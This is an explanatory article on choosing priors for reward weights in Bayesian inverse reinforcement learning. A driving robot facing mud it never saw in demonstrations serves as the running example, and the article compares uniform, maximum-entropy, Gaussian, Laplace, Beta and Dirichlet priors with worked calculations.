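# Choice of prior for reward weights in Bayesian reward learning

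## Learning reward weights from demonstrations

Bayesian reward learning methods let a robot or other artificial agent infer what people want by watching them act. The agent represents what they want as a reward function, which assigns every situation a number, higher for better situations. It starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions, called the prior, and updates it after observing a person do a task. When the person's behaviour fits several reward functions equally well, the prior determines which of them the agent considers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether a prior should encode knowledge of the world or assume as little as possible.

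*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness et al., 2021) simulates a ground robot that has to drive itself around a village. A person first steers it by remote control through a part of the village where the open ground is either grass or asphalt, and keeps almost entirely to the asphalt. Later the robot has to find its own way through another part, where there is also mud. Even in this simple case, the demonstration doesn't show what reward weight the robot should give mud.

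### States, features and weights

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, the cells of a map the robot can occupy), a set of actions (drive to a neighbouring cell), a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. It often also has a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward on average. A trajectory ξ is the sequence of states the robot passes through, sometimes with the actions. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of a person or other expert doing the task.

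A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as "this cell is mud". The list of a state's features is φ(s). With the terrains in the order asphalt, grass, mud, an asphalt cell has φ(s) = (1, 0, 0) and a mud cell has φ(s) = (0, 0, 1). Each feature carries a reward weight, the number that states how good or bad one unit of it is, and the reward of a state is the weighted sum:

R(s) = w·φ(s)

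If w were (1, −0.5, −2), an asphalt cell would be worth 1, a grass cell −0.5 and a mud cell −2. Without discounting, the reward of a trajectory ξ is w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts how many cells of each kind the robot crossed. A route over eight cells of asphalt and two of grass has a reward of 8 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 7.

The linear form cannot represent mud that is harmless on flat ground but dangerous on a slope, unless someone adds a feature for muddy slopes. The robot must also be able to recognise mud. In the village, the robot has a mud feature but no experience of how a person treats mud.

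### Why learn a reward

Even with only three weights, writing the reward by hand means deciding how many metres of detour one metre of grass is worth, and real tasks have many more such trade-offs. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), gave the example of driving, which people can do even though they would struggle to write down exactly how they balance one consideration against another. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), point out that optimisation itself creates a further danger, because a planner that maximises a slightly wrong reward can exploit the error in ways its designer never intended. Showing the robot what to do is often quicker and safer than writing the reward by hand.

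The robot could also copy the driver without learning a reward. This approach, called behaviour cloning, fits a function from states to actions on the recorded data. Its known weakness is covariate shift. Small errors take the robot into states the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse, so it drifts further. Gammelli and colleagues contrast the two approaches with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never reached. A robot that has inferred that the expert prefers high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through streets that weren't in the demonstrations. The reward is also still useful when the robot's vehicle differs from the expert's, since the best actions for one may not be the best for the other.

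Ramachandran and Amir argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that the reward is usually the most compact and transferable description of a task, and that the agent can use it to compute a new policy when the environment changes. But a reward transfers only to the extent that its weights are right in the new environment, such as one with mud.

### Many rewards fit the same driving

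Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function. The founding paper, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, begins by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large and includes some useless reward functions. For example, if every weight is zero, all routes earn the same reward, so any route a driver takes is optimal. The same is true of any reward function that gives every state an equal value, at least when the routes being compared are equally long. The scale of the weights is also undetermined, because doubling them all doesn't change which route is best.

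Even without these, less trivial ambiguities remain. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in which an expert keeps choosing an action that leads at random to any of three states. A high reward at any one of the three would explain the choice, and the expert's behaviour does not reveal which. Researchers therefore call IRL ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a unique answer.

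More demonstrations in the same environment do not determine which reward explains the expert's behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a learner that already knows the expert's exact policy, as if from infinitely many demonstrations. There is still a "feasible set" of many rewards consistent with that policy, whether the learner models the expert as perfectly optimal or as noisy in either of two standard ways. These rewards all fit the expert's behaviour in the original environment but can lead to different behaviour in a new one.

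Many IRL methods deal with this by adding a criterion that selects one reward. Maximum-margin methods find weights under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. Maximum entropy IRL models demonstrators as exponentially more likely to take higher-reward trajectories, then fits the single weight vector that makes the demonstrations most probable. Despite its name, this method does not place a prior over rewards.

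### Bayes' rule for weights

The Bayesian approach keeps all the candidates and assigns each a probability. Writing D for the set of demonstrations,

P(w | D) = P(D | w) P(w) / P(D)

Here P(w) is the prior, the belief about the weights before any demonstration. P(D | w) is the likelihood, the probability that a driver with weights w would have produced these recordings. P(w | D) is the posterior, the belief after combining the two, and P(D) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the demonstrations are independent given the weights, the likelihood is a product with one factor per demonstration. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the transition probabilities appear in both numerator and denominator and cancel, so the environment's randomness mostly drops out of the calculation.

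Ramachandran and Amir list several practical advantages. The learner does not need the expert's complete policy or the assumption that the expert is infallible. It can also combine evidence from several experts and include outside knowledge about the task in the prior, P(w).

### Two models of the demonstrator

The likelihood requires a model of how people act on their preferences. In both standard models, the demonstrator can make mistakes, but mistakes that lose more reward are less likely.

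Ramachandran and Amir model single actions. Let Q\*(s, a; w) be the expected total reward, under weights w, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The probability of the action is then

P(a | s, w) ∝ exp(β Q\*(s, a; w))

and the likelihood of a demonstration is the product over its steps. The other model, taken from maximum entropy IRL, treats the trajectory as one choice:

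P(ξ | w) = exp(β w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(ξ′)) over every trajectory ξ′ the driver could have taken. Ellis and colleagues build on this second model. Both are still in everyday use: *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) adopts a version of the action model, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) the trajectory model with β fixed at 1.

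The trajectory version is easier to read but less suited to random environments. If wheels slip, a driver cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance and can only respond to each slip as it happens. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) use an action-level model for this reason in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, while Gammelli and colleagues adjust the trajectory formula by multiplying in the transition probabilities. Both models take a lot of computation. The action-level model requires solving a planning problem for every candidate w, and the trajectory model requires a sum over all trajectories, which in practice must be approximated.

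The parameter β expresses how much confidence the learner places in the demonstrator. At β = 0 the model describes someone who acts at random, and as β grows without limit it describes someone who never errs. (Notation varies. Ramachandran and Amir write α, and Lazzati and Metelli put 1/β in the exponent, so that their large β means more noise.)

Suppose two routes of five cells lead to the goal, one all asphalt and the other all grass. The robot considers only three candidate pairs of weights for asphalt and grass, gives each pair a prior probability of one third, and assumes β = 0.2. Under the weights (1, 0), the asphalt route earns 5 and the grass route 0, so the trajectory model gives the asphalt route a probability of e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.73. The driver takes the asphalt route every time.

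| Weights (asphalt, grass) | Chance of taking asphalt | Belief after one trip | Belief after five trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 49% | 86% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 33% | 13% |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | 18% | 0.6% |

With β = 1 the first trip alone would have cut the belief in (0, 1) to under half a percent.

The equal weights in the middle row are compatible with any driving if the only requirement is that the driving be optimal. Under a noisy model, they imply that the driver picks at random, and five asphalt trips in a row are evidence against that. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the corresponding point about the maximum entropy setting and objects to using the constant reward to argue that every IRL problem is hopeless. Much ambiguity remains, however. Weights of (3, 2) would give the same chances as (1, 0), because the formula uses only the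 difference in reward between the routes. Doubling the weights and halving β also leaves the chances unchanged, so the learner cannot separate the strength of a preference from how carefully the driver acts on it.

Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. They prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of that person's true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A robot that assumes too high a β therefore treats a mistake as strong evidence of a preference. In simulated grid worlds, where the reward was a weighted sum of cell colours, they compared a robot that assumed β = 1 with one that had first estimated β from behaviour on tasks with a known reward. The second robot learned clearly better when the simulated people were very erratic. They advise erring towards a low β, which gives the prior more influence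 on the result because each demonstration changes the robot's belief less.

### Harm from what the reward leaves out

In this literature, a side effect is harm an agent does because its reward leaves something out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because a reward that covers only one part of the world leaves the robot indifferent to the rest. A designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could do many other kinds of damage. The paper separately discusses distributional shift, which occurs when an agent leaves the environment it learned in, for instance when a robot that learned to clean offices goes to work on a factory floor.

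*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that involves both problems. An engineer writes a reward for a robot that she expects to encounter only grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. She would have wanted it to avoid the lava. But a reward that penalises lava and a reward that ignores it produce identical behaviour wherever there is no lava, so testing in her training environment could not have exposed the omission.

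Nobody in the village wrote a reward down, but learning one from demonstrations still leaves a gap. The demonstrations included no mud, so a driver who dreads mud and a driver who would happily plough through it could have left the same recordings. Now the robot is at the edge of a muddy stretch with its goal on the far side, and a longer asphalt route goes around. The detour wastes time and energy if mud is about as good as asphalt, but the short route ends the trip if the robot will sink. To compare the two routes, its planner needs a value for the weight on mud, or at least a range of values with probabilities, and the demonstrations alone don't provide either.

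## What demonstrations say about a feature they never show

More driving in the same part of the village would not help. The trajectory model divides exp(β w·φ(ξ)) for the route the driver took by Z(w), the sum of the same expression over every route the driver could have taken. Mud adds the mud weight times the number of mud cells on the route to w·φ(ξ). If this part of the village has no mud, that number is 0 for every possible route, so the mud weight drops out of both the numerator and Z(w). The recordings are then equally probable whether the mud weight is −1,000 or +1,000. Statisticians say that the likelihood is flat in the mud weight.

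The action model gives the same result, because if the driver cannot reach any mud, no mud weight changes any Q\*.

Bayes' rule does the rest. Let v stand for all the other weights. Since the likelihood depends only on v,

P(w_mud, v | D) ∝ P(D | v) P(v) P(w_mud | v)

and dividing by the posterior for v leaves

P(w_mud | v, D) = P(w_mud | v)

For any given values of the other weights, the demonstrations leave the robot's probability distribution over the mud weight unchanged. If the prior also treats the mud weight as independent of the others, then P(w_mud | D) = P(w_mud), no matter how many demonstrations the robot sees.

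Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, states the same result for any model in which the data depend on only some of the parameters, and illustrates it with an HIV survey of 787 people in which 36 test results were missing. Suppose an analyst has no idea what share of the missing results would have been positive, and so gives that share a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The posterior for the share is still uniform after the other 751 results, and would be after any number of further results. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, calls this the absence of a "Bayesian free lunch". A proper prior always makes the analysis possible, but some quantities will have the same posterior as prior. With an improper prior, one whose total probability is infinite, the posterior can be improper too. Ramachandran and Amir suggest such a prior for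 anyone who doesn't want to set a bound on the rewards. If the demonstrations never show mud, the posterior for its weight under that prior would not have a mean.

Methods without a prior have the same problem. In maximum entropy IRL, the learner adjusts each weight according to the difference between how often the feature occurs in the demonstrations and how often the current weights predict it will occur. If a terrain is absent from the environment, both frequencies are zero. Ellis and colleagues point out that the weight then stays at the arbitrary value the programmer gave it, which acts as a prior.

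Demonstrations can't be used to learn a feature's weight if every possible route has the same amount of that feature, even if the amount isn't zero. If every route to the goal crossed exactly two cells of mud, the mud weight would change all their rewards equally and cancel again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any constant shift in the features. The same problem arises in their lava example, where an engineer writes the reward down. Their model assumes only that she is more likely to choose a reward the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, so the robot has no reason to trust the lava weight she wrote.

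### Five choices between asphalt and grass

A small calculation shows what the robot ends up believing about grass. The asphalt weight is fixed at 0, the grass weight is −2, −1, 0 or 1 with prior probability one quarter each, and β = 1. In each of five demonstrations, the driver chooses between one cell of asphalt and one cell of grass, and takes the asphalt. The probability of that choice is 1 / (1 + exp(w_grass)), so the likelihood of all five choices is that probability raised to the fifth power.

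| Grass weight | Chance of choosing asphalt | Belief before | Belief after five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 25% | 69% |
| −1 | 0.73 | 25% | 27% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 25% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 25% | 0.2% |

The mean grass weight falls from −0.5 to about −1.64. The mud weight has the same four possible values and the same prior, independent of the grass weight. None of the five choices involved mud, so each value keeps its 25% probability and the mean mud weight stays at −0.5.

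Before the demonstrations, the robot rated grass and mud equally. Afterwards, if it plans with the mean weights, it will cross three cells of mud (−1.5) to avoid one of grass (−1.64). The robot has learned nothing about mud, which now ranks above grass only because the driver taught the robot to avoid grass.

### Mud the driver could have crossed

Recordings also contain no mud when the driver avoids it, but the likelihood is then different because the muddy routes are among the alternatives in the denominator. If the five choices had been between asphalt and mud, the arithmetic in the table would apply to mud instead, and the mean of its weight would fall to −1.64.

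How much the robot learns about mud from seeing people avoid a muddy route depends on how attractive the route was otherwise. Suppose the only muddy route also crossed three cells of grass, and grass had a known weight of −2. Hardly anyone would take that route, whatever they thought of mud, so five demonstrations that avoid it would move the mean mud weight only from −0.5 to about −0.51.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this reasoning to infer what a demonstrator was not allowed to do. They start from a known reward and look for the prohibition that would make the demonstrations most probable. A prohibition removes trajectories from the likelihood's denominator, which makes the demonstrations more probable if the demonstrator would otherwise have been likely to take those trajectories. The best candidate therefore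 rules out as much expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the demonstrator did. Forbidding mud where there is none removes no trajectories, so the probability of the demonstrations doesn't change.

All of this relies on the robot knowing what the alternatives were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging. In one of their simulations, a person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long one that crossed lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. As a result, it formed a badly wrong belief about the rewards and planned worse. Such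 mistakes are not always harmful. When they randomly mismatched the person's set of alternatives with the set the robot assumed, the median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch they tested. But a robot that wrongly believes a driver could have cut through a muddy field will infer from an ordinary trip that the driver strongly dislikes mud, and a robot that doesn't know the field was there will miss real evidence of such a dislike.

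A robot's environment may also hold traces of choices nobody recorded. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) observes that if a robot arrives in a room full of unbroken vases, the people there before it probably took care not to break them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes the same inference from a pristine carpet beside a paved path. In the village, a muddy shortcut with no wheel tracks would likewise suggest that people avoided it, provided that they had been driving in the area and the rain hadn't washed the tracks out.

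### When grass carries information about mud

So far the prior has treated the mud weight as independent of the others, but a designer may not believe that. Drivers who dislike grass may do so because it is soft, in which case they probably dislike mud too. A prior can express this as a correlation between the two weights. Demonstrations without mud still cannot change the robot's belief about mud given any particular grass weight, but the robot learns from them which grass weights are plausible, and this changes its overall belief about mud.

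If the two weights have a joint Gaussian prior with means μ, standard deviations σ and correlation ρ, the expected mud weight for a known grass weight is

E[w_mud | w_grass] = μ_mud + ρ (σ_mud / σ_grass) (w_grass − μ_grass)

When the grass weight is uncertain, its posterior mean takes the place of w_grass. (With several seen features, the general form is E[w_mud | v] = μ_mud + Σ_mv Σ_vv⁻¹ (v − μ_v), where Σ_mv holds the covariances of mud with the seen weights and Σ_vv those of the seen weights with each other.)

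The grass prior in the table wasn't Gaussian, but the formula only needs the expected mud weight to be a straight-line function of the grass weight. With ρ = 0.8 and equal standard deviations, the fall in the grass mean from −0.5 to −1.64 takes the mud mean down to

−0.5 + 0.8 × (−1.14) ≈ −1.41

One cell of mud is now nearly as bad as one of grass. But under the Gaussian prior, even knowing the grass weight exactly would leave 1 − ρ² of the original variance in the mud weight, which is 36% here.

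With ρ = −0.8, the same five demonstrations would raise the mud mean to about +0.41, and the robot would seek out mud. The demonstrations cannot show which correlation is right. In Gustafson's framework, the probability that a model assigns to the data depends only on its prior for the parameters that affect the data. Two priors that are the same for grass and asphalt therefore predict the recordings equally well, however they connect grass to mud. The correlation has to come from prior knowledge, just as a low mean for mud would. It lets demonstrations about one terrain inform the estimate for another, which is useful if the connection is real. Ramachandran and Amir built a prior of this general kind for adventure games, where neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards.

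Limits on the weights can connect them too. If all the weights have to be positive and sum to one, a robot that learns asphalt has a high weight also learns that less is left for mud.

### Planning with the average reward

The robot still has to turn its belief into a route. The most common answer, expected-reward planning, comes with a theorem by Ramachandran and Amir. Suppose the true reward function is R and the robot follows policy π. Write V^π(R) for the list of total discounted rewards it can expect, one for each state it might start from, and V\*(R) for the same list under the best policy for R. The policy loss is the size of the gap,

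‖V\*(R) − V^π(R)‖_p

where p says how to combine the gaps at different states (p = 1 adds them up). The robot doesn't know R, so it looks for the policy with the smallest expected loss under its posterior. Their Theorem 3 states that this is the optimal policy for a single reward function, the posterior mean E[R].

The proof depends on linearity. For a fixed policy with transition matrix T^π,

V^π(R) = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ R

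Because the matrix does not depend on the reward, the average of V^π(R) over the posterior is V^π(E[R]), the value of the same policy under the mean reward. The optimal policy for E[R] maximises this value at every state. V\*(R) is never smaller than V^π(R) and doesn't depend on the robot's policy, so the optimal policy for E[R] also minimises the average gap between V\*(R) and V^π(R).

This argument covers only p = 1 or a robot with one starting state. The published theorem claims every p, which is too strong. Suppose there are two starting states and two equally likely reward functions, and p = ∞, so that only the larger of the losses at the two states counts. At the first state, one action loses 10 under the second reward function and the other loses 10.1 under the first. At the second state, one action loses 10 under the first reward function and the other loses 10.1 under the second.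 At both states, planning with the mean reward picks the action that loses 10, so the larger loss is 10 whichever reward function is true. Picking the action that loses 10 at the first state and the one that loses 10.1 at the second puts both losses under the second reward function. The larger loss is then 10.1 under that function and 0 under the first, which averages to 5.05.

Minimising the robot's average shortfall is still the same as planning with an average reward when the robot leaves the streets where it was trained. Lazzati and Metelli prove this for a new environment, possibly with extra constraints on what the robot may do.

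Still, the theorem only guarantees the best policy on average over the posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports results for 100 small random gridworlds, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the truly optimal policy scores 100 under the true reward. The policy derived from the mean reward, computed with a sampler that closely approximates the exact posterior, scored 112 on average over the posterior, while the truly optimal policy scored 64. Under the true reward, the mean-reward policy scored 75. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells in each world, and the posterior was still wide over much of the rest.

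For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the mean reward of a cell is E[w]·φ(s). An expected-reward planner therefore uses only the mean of mud's weight, not its spread, and if the prior treats mud as independent, that mean comes straight from the prior. A robot that is sure mud is worth exactly 0 will choose the same routes as one that gives mud a 99% chance of being worth 0.1 and a 1% chance of being worth −9.9, because both means are 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned for the worst case instead because averaging would have discarded the uncertainty they had worked to obtain.

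This holds only if the robot expects to learn nothing more. *Probabilities, weights, sums* notes that two distributions over reward functions with the same mean are equivalent for an agent only if no further information will help it tell those functions apart. If the robot could stop and ask, the 1% chance of −9.9 might well justify a question. In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, michaelcohen (2023) uses the same point against the intuition that an agent unsure of its goals will naturally act more conservatively. Uncertainty, however great, gives the agent no reason to do so if it expects no future observation to change its mind.

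In the village, the robot has no one to ask. When nothing is known about the rewards beforehand, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax. This prior gives the mud weight a mean of zero, whatever the value of Rmax. Asphalt also has a weight of zero, and every cell travelled carries a small penalty, so a robot that maximises expected reward will drive into the mud whenever that route is shorter.

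## Uniform, maximum-entropy and Dirichlet priors and what each assumes

The mean of zero comes from the limits. A uniform prior gives equal probability to every weight between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. For n weights its density is

P(w) = 1 / (b − a)ⁿ

inside this box and 0 outside it. The weights are independent, so if the demonstrations never show mud, its mean weight stays at the midpoint, (a + b)/2. Ramachandran and Amir get zero because they use the same Rmax on both sides.

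A uniform prior can imply a strong preference, depending on its limits. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) test ways of choosing which demonstrations to request. In one of their gridworlds, the goal is worth 100 and a neutral cell −1, while mud, water and lava each have a uniform prior from −100 to 0. The mean for mud is −50, so without discounting, an expected-reward planner would cross 49 neutral cells to avoid one cell of mud. With a range of −100 to 100, the mean would be 0 and the planner would prefer mud to neutral cells.

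### The range of a uniform prior

The range also affects what the robot learns about terrain it has seen. We can return to the example of five choices of asphalt over grass, with asphalt at 0 and β = 1, but now with uniform priors between −R and R on the grass and mud weights.

| R | Mean grass weight after five choices | Mean mud weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 10 | −5.9 | 0 |
| 100 | −51 | 0 |

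A driver with a grass weight of −10 would take the asphalt almost every time, and so would one with a weight of −100, so we can't tell them apart from the recordings. If the uniform prior covers a wide range, the posterior mean therefore ends up near the middle of the negative half of that range, and it changes with the lower limit we choose.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that their sampling algorithm runs quickly under a uniform prior if Rmax shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. They say this is hardly a restriction because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards. Scaling up leaves the best policy for the mean reward unchanged, but if β stays the same, a smaller range makes all the driver's options nearly equally likely, so the demonstrations have less influence. With R = 0.1, the mean grass weight in the example is about −0.008, which scales up tenfold to −0.08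 rather than −0.56.

Ramachandran and Amir's improper flat prior sets P(w) = 1 for all real weights. StatLect's online lecture *Uninformative prior* notes that such a prior often still leads to a proper posterior. It cannot do so for the weight on unseen mud, where the likelihood is flat. The posterior is also improper for the grass weight if the driver always chose asphalt, because the likelihood then approaches 1 as the grass weight goes to minus infinity, and the integral over that weight is infinite.

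Ellis and colleagues use a grid in which each of three weights can be −2, −1, 0 or 1, giving 4³ = 64 weight vectors. They exclude the four vectors whose weights are all equal, because any driving would be equally good under those, and give each of the other 60 a probability of 1/60. Each value of the mud weight occurs in 15 of the 60, so its prior mean is −0.5. The mean is negative only because the grid has two negative values and one positive value. On a grid from −1 to 2, it would be +0.5.

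### Balls and spheres

Since doubling all the weights doesn't change which route is best, many researchers limit the length of the weight vector instead of each weight separately. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) uses a uniform prior on the unit ball, on the grounds that nothing is known about the weights beforehand. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) confines the weights to the unit hypersphere, where their squares sum to one.

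A uniform prior on the hypersphere gives every weight a mean of zero and a variance of 1/n. The number of features therefore affects how large the robot expects each weight to be. With three features the standard deviation is 0.58, and with a hundred it is 0.1. The weights also depend on each other. If the robot knew the asphalt and grass weights exactly, the size of the mud weight would follow from

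w_mud = ±√(1 − w_asphalt² − w_grass²)

but the sign would remain a coin toss.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) constrains the absolute values of the weights to sum to one. To sample uniformly from the surface this defines, its algorithm draws each weight from the density exp(−|x|)/2, then divides them all by the sum of their absolute values. The weight of an unseen feature has a mean of zero.

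All of these priors are uniform over weights, but this does not make them uniform over behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli point out that a uniform prior over a box of rewards favours some policies over others.

### Maximum entropy as a rule for choosing priors

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a more general rule in 1968. As StatLect describes it, the designer writes down what is known as constraints on the prior, then picks the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that satisfy them. For a weight with finitely many possible values, entropy is

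H = −Σ p_k log p_k

and it is largest when the probabilities are as even as the constraints allow. For a continuous weight, an integral replaces the sum. The designer then also has to choose a base measure, a scale on which to call a distribution even, and StatLect describes this choice as often arbitrary or subjective. On the ordinary scale of the weights, three common constraints give three familiar distributions.

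| What the designer knows about the weight | Maximum-entropy density | Mean for an unseen feature |
|---|---|---|
| It lies between a and b | Uniform: 1 / (b − a) | (a + b)/2 |
| It is positive, with mean μ | Exponential: (1/μ) exp(−w/μ) | μ |
| It has mean μ and variance σ² | Gaussian: exp(−(w − μ)²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) | μ |

In each case the designer sets the mean, either directly or through the limits. An expected-reward planner uses only the mean, so the maximum-entropy principle does not supply the one number the planner needs for mud. Maximum entropy can also produce a strongly informed prior. Suppose the mud weight can be −2, −1, 0 or 1 and the designer is sure only that its mean should be −1. The maximum-entropy probabilities are then 42%, 28%, 18% and 12%, each about two thirds of the one before.

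The exponential prior assumes every weight is positive, so it rules out harmful features. A designer who knows that mud is bad, and roughly how bad, would put the exponential prior on −w instead.

Ramachandran and Amir use maximum entropy differently. They argue that, when nothing else is known, it justifies treating the rewards of different states as independent and identically distributed. Independence follows from the standard result that, if the distribution of each reward is given, their joint entropy is greatest when they are independent. But under this prior, a dislike of grass can't count as evidence about mud. And because the rewards belong to states, not features, learning that one muddy cell is bad wouldn't change the robot's belief about the next muddy cell.

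### Maximum entropy IRL

Maximum entropy IRL applies the same principle to the driver's trajectories. Let φ̄ be the average feature counts in the demonstrations. Among all probability distributions over trajectories, the method looks for the one with the greatest entropy whose expected feature counts match:

Σ P(ξ) φ(ξ) = φ̄

The solution has the form P(ξ) ∝ exp(w·φ(ξ)), which is the trajectory model with β = 1. Each weight is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that enforces the constraint for one feature. If the training environment has no mud, the mud constraint reduces to 0 = 0, which every distribution satisfies, so the mud weight can take any value.

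In practice, a program finds the weights by gradient ascent on the average log-likelihood. The slope for mud's weight is always zero, so that weight keeps its starting value. When Ellis and colleagues trained the method on their village demonstrations, they got weights of 0.567 for asphalt, −0.304 for grass and 0.000 for mud, so a robot with these weights prefers mud to grass.

Choi and Kim (2011) show in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum entropy IRL returns the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single most probable reward function, under a uniform prior. For unseen mud, every value in the range ties for most probable, so the program returns the one it started from. A Gaussian prior with mean zero would break the tie by adding −w_mud/σ² to the slope, which pulls the mud weight to zero from any starting point.

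Choi and Kim also measured the effect of such a prior, in gridworlds of 24 by 24 cells with 36 regions, each with its own weight. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian. The weights from maximum entropy IRL were an average distance of 6.05 from the true ones. Combining the maximum entropy likelihood with the correct Gaussian prior reduced that distance to 0.83. The resulting policies differed much less, with values 0.33 and 0.19 below the expert's, respectively. They tested the policies in the same gridworlds as the demonstrations, where a wrong weight often makes little difference to the best route.

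Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that maximum entropy approaches guarantee a policy close to the demonstrator's, so the learner will almost certainly do neither much better nor much worse than the demonstrator. The robot learns nothing about mud elsewhere by matching the demonstrator in the training streets.

The phrase has a third use. In maximum entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its own actions random. This changes the agent's objective and involves no prior over weights. It doesn't remove the ambiguity in IRL either. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the reward functions that would make a given policy optimal under this objective:

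r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)] + ν_t(s)

Here ν can be any function of state and time that is zero at the final time step, so even knowing the policy exactly leaves one free number for each state at every earlier time step.

### Gaussian, Laplace and Beta priors

Ramachandran and Amir suggest three more priors for the reward r of a state. If most states have negligible rewards, they recommend a Gaussian with mean zero or a Laplace distribution,

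P(r) = exp(−|r|/b) / (2b)

which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails. They also show that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's original IRL algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior.

The weight of an unseen feature has a mean of zero under the Gaussian and Laplace priors, as it does under a uniform prior with symmetric limits. The three priors differ in how much probability they give to very bad values. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the mud weight has a 1% chance of being below −1.70 under the uniform prior, −2.33 under the Gaussian and −2.77 under the Laplace. A planner that maximizes expected reward would treat the three priors alike because their means are equal, but a cautious planner might not.

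For planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and most other states have low or negative ones, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Beta distribution. With x = r/Rmax between 0 and 1, its density is

P(r) = 1 / (π Rmax √(x(1 − x)))

The 2007 paper's Beta density is high near 0 and near Rmax, but it is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as common as low ones. An unseen state has an expected reward of Rmax/2 and cannot have a negative reward. A Beta distribution weighted towards zero would fit the description better. The paper also omits the constant π Rmax from this density, and its Laplace formula is off by a factor of two, but neither error affects the posterior because constants cancel in Bayes' rule.

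Gaussian priors are common in current work, partly because they are easy to compute with. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* approximates the posterior with a Gaussian, and in a small discrete environment a Gaussian prior gives an exact formula for how far that approximation is from the prior. However, tests can make the prior look better than it is. Bajgar and colleagues drew the true rewards in two of their three kinds of gridworld from the same zero-mean Gaussian that the learner used as its prior, so the prior was correct by construction.

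### The Dirichlet prior

A Dirichlet prior treats the weights as shares of a fixed total. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. The set of all such weight vectors is called the simplex, and for three features it is a triangle. The density is

P(w) = (1 / B(α)) ∏ wᵢ^(αᵢ − 1)

where B(α) is a constant that makes the total probability one and each feature has its own positive parameter αᵢ. Writing α₀ for the sum of the parameters and mᵢ for the mean of weight i,

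mᵢ = αᵢ / α₀

Var(wᵢ) = mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) / (α₀ + 1)

A feature's expected share of the total weight is its α divided by the sum of all the αs, and a larger sum makes the prior more confident. With α = 4 for asphalt, 2 for grass and 1.01 for mud, the expected shares are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and the standard deviation of the mud share is 0.12. Multiplying every α by ten leaves the expected shares unchanged but reduces that standard deviation to 0.04.

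The designer has to set each α by judgement. In many applications, α works like a count of earlier observations, and new data add to that count. Demonstrations can't be added this way because the driver's choices depend on the weights through the exponential model.

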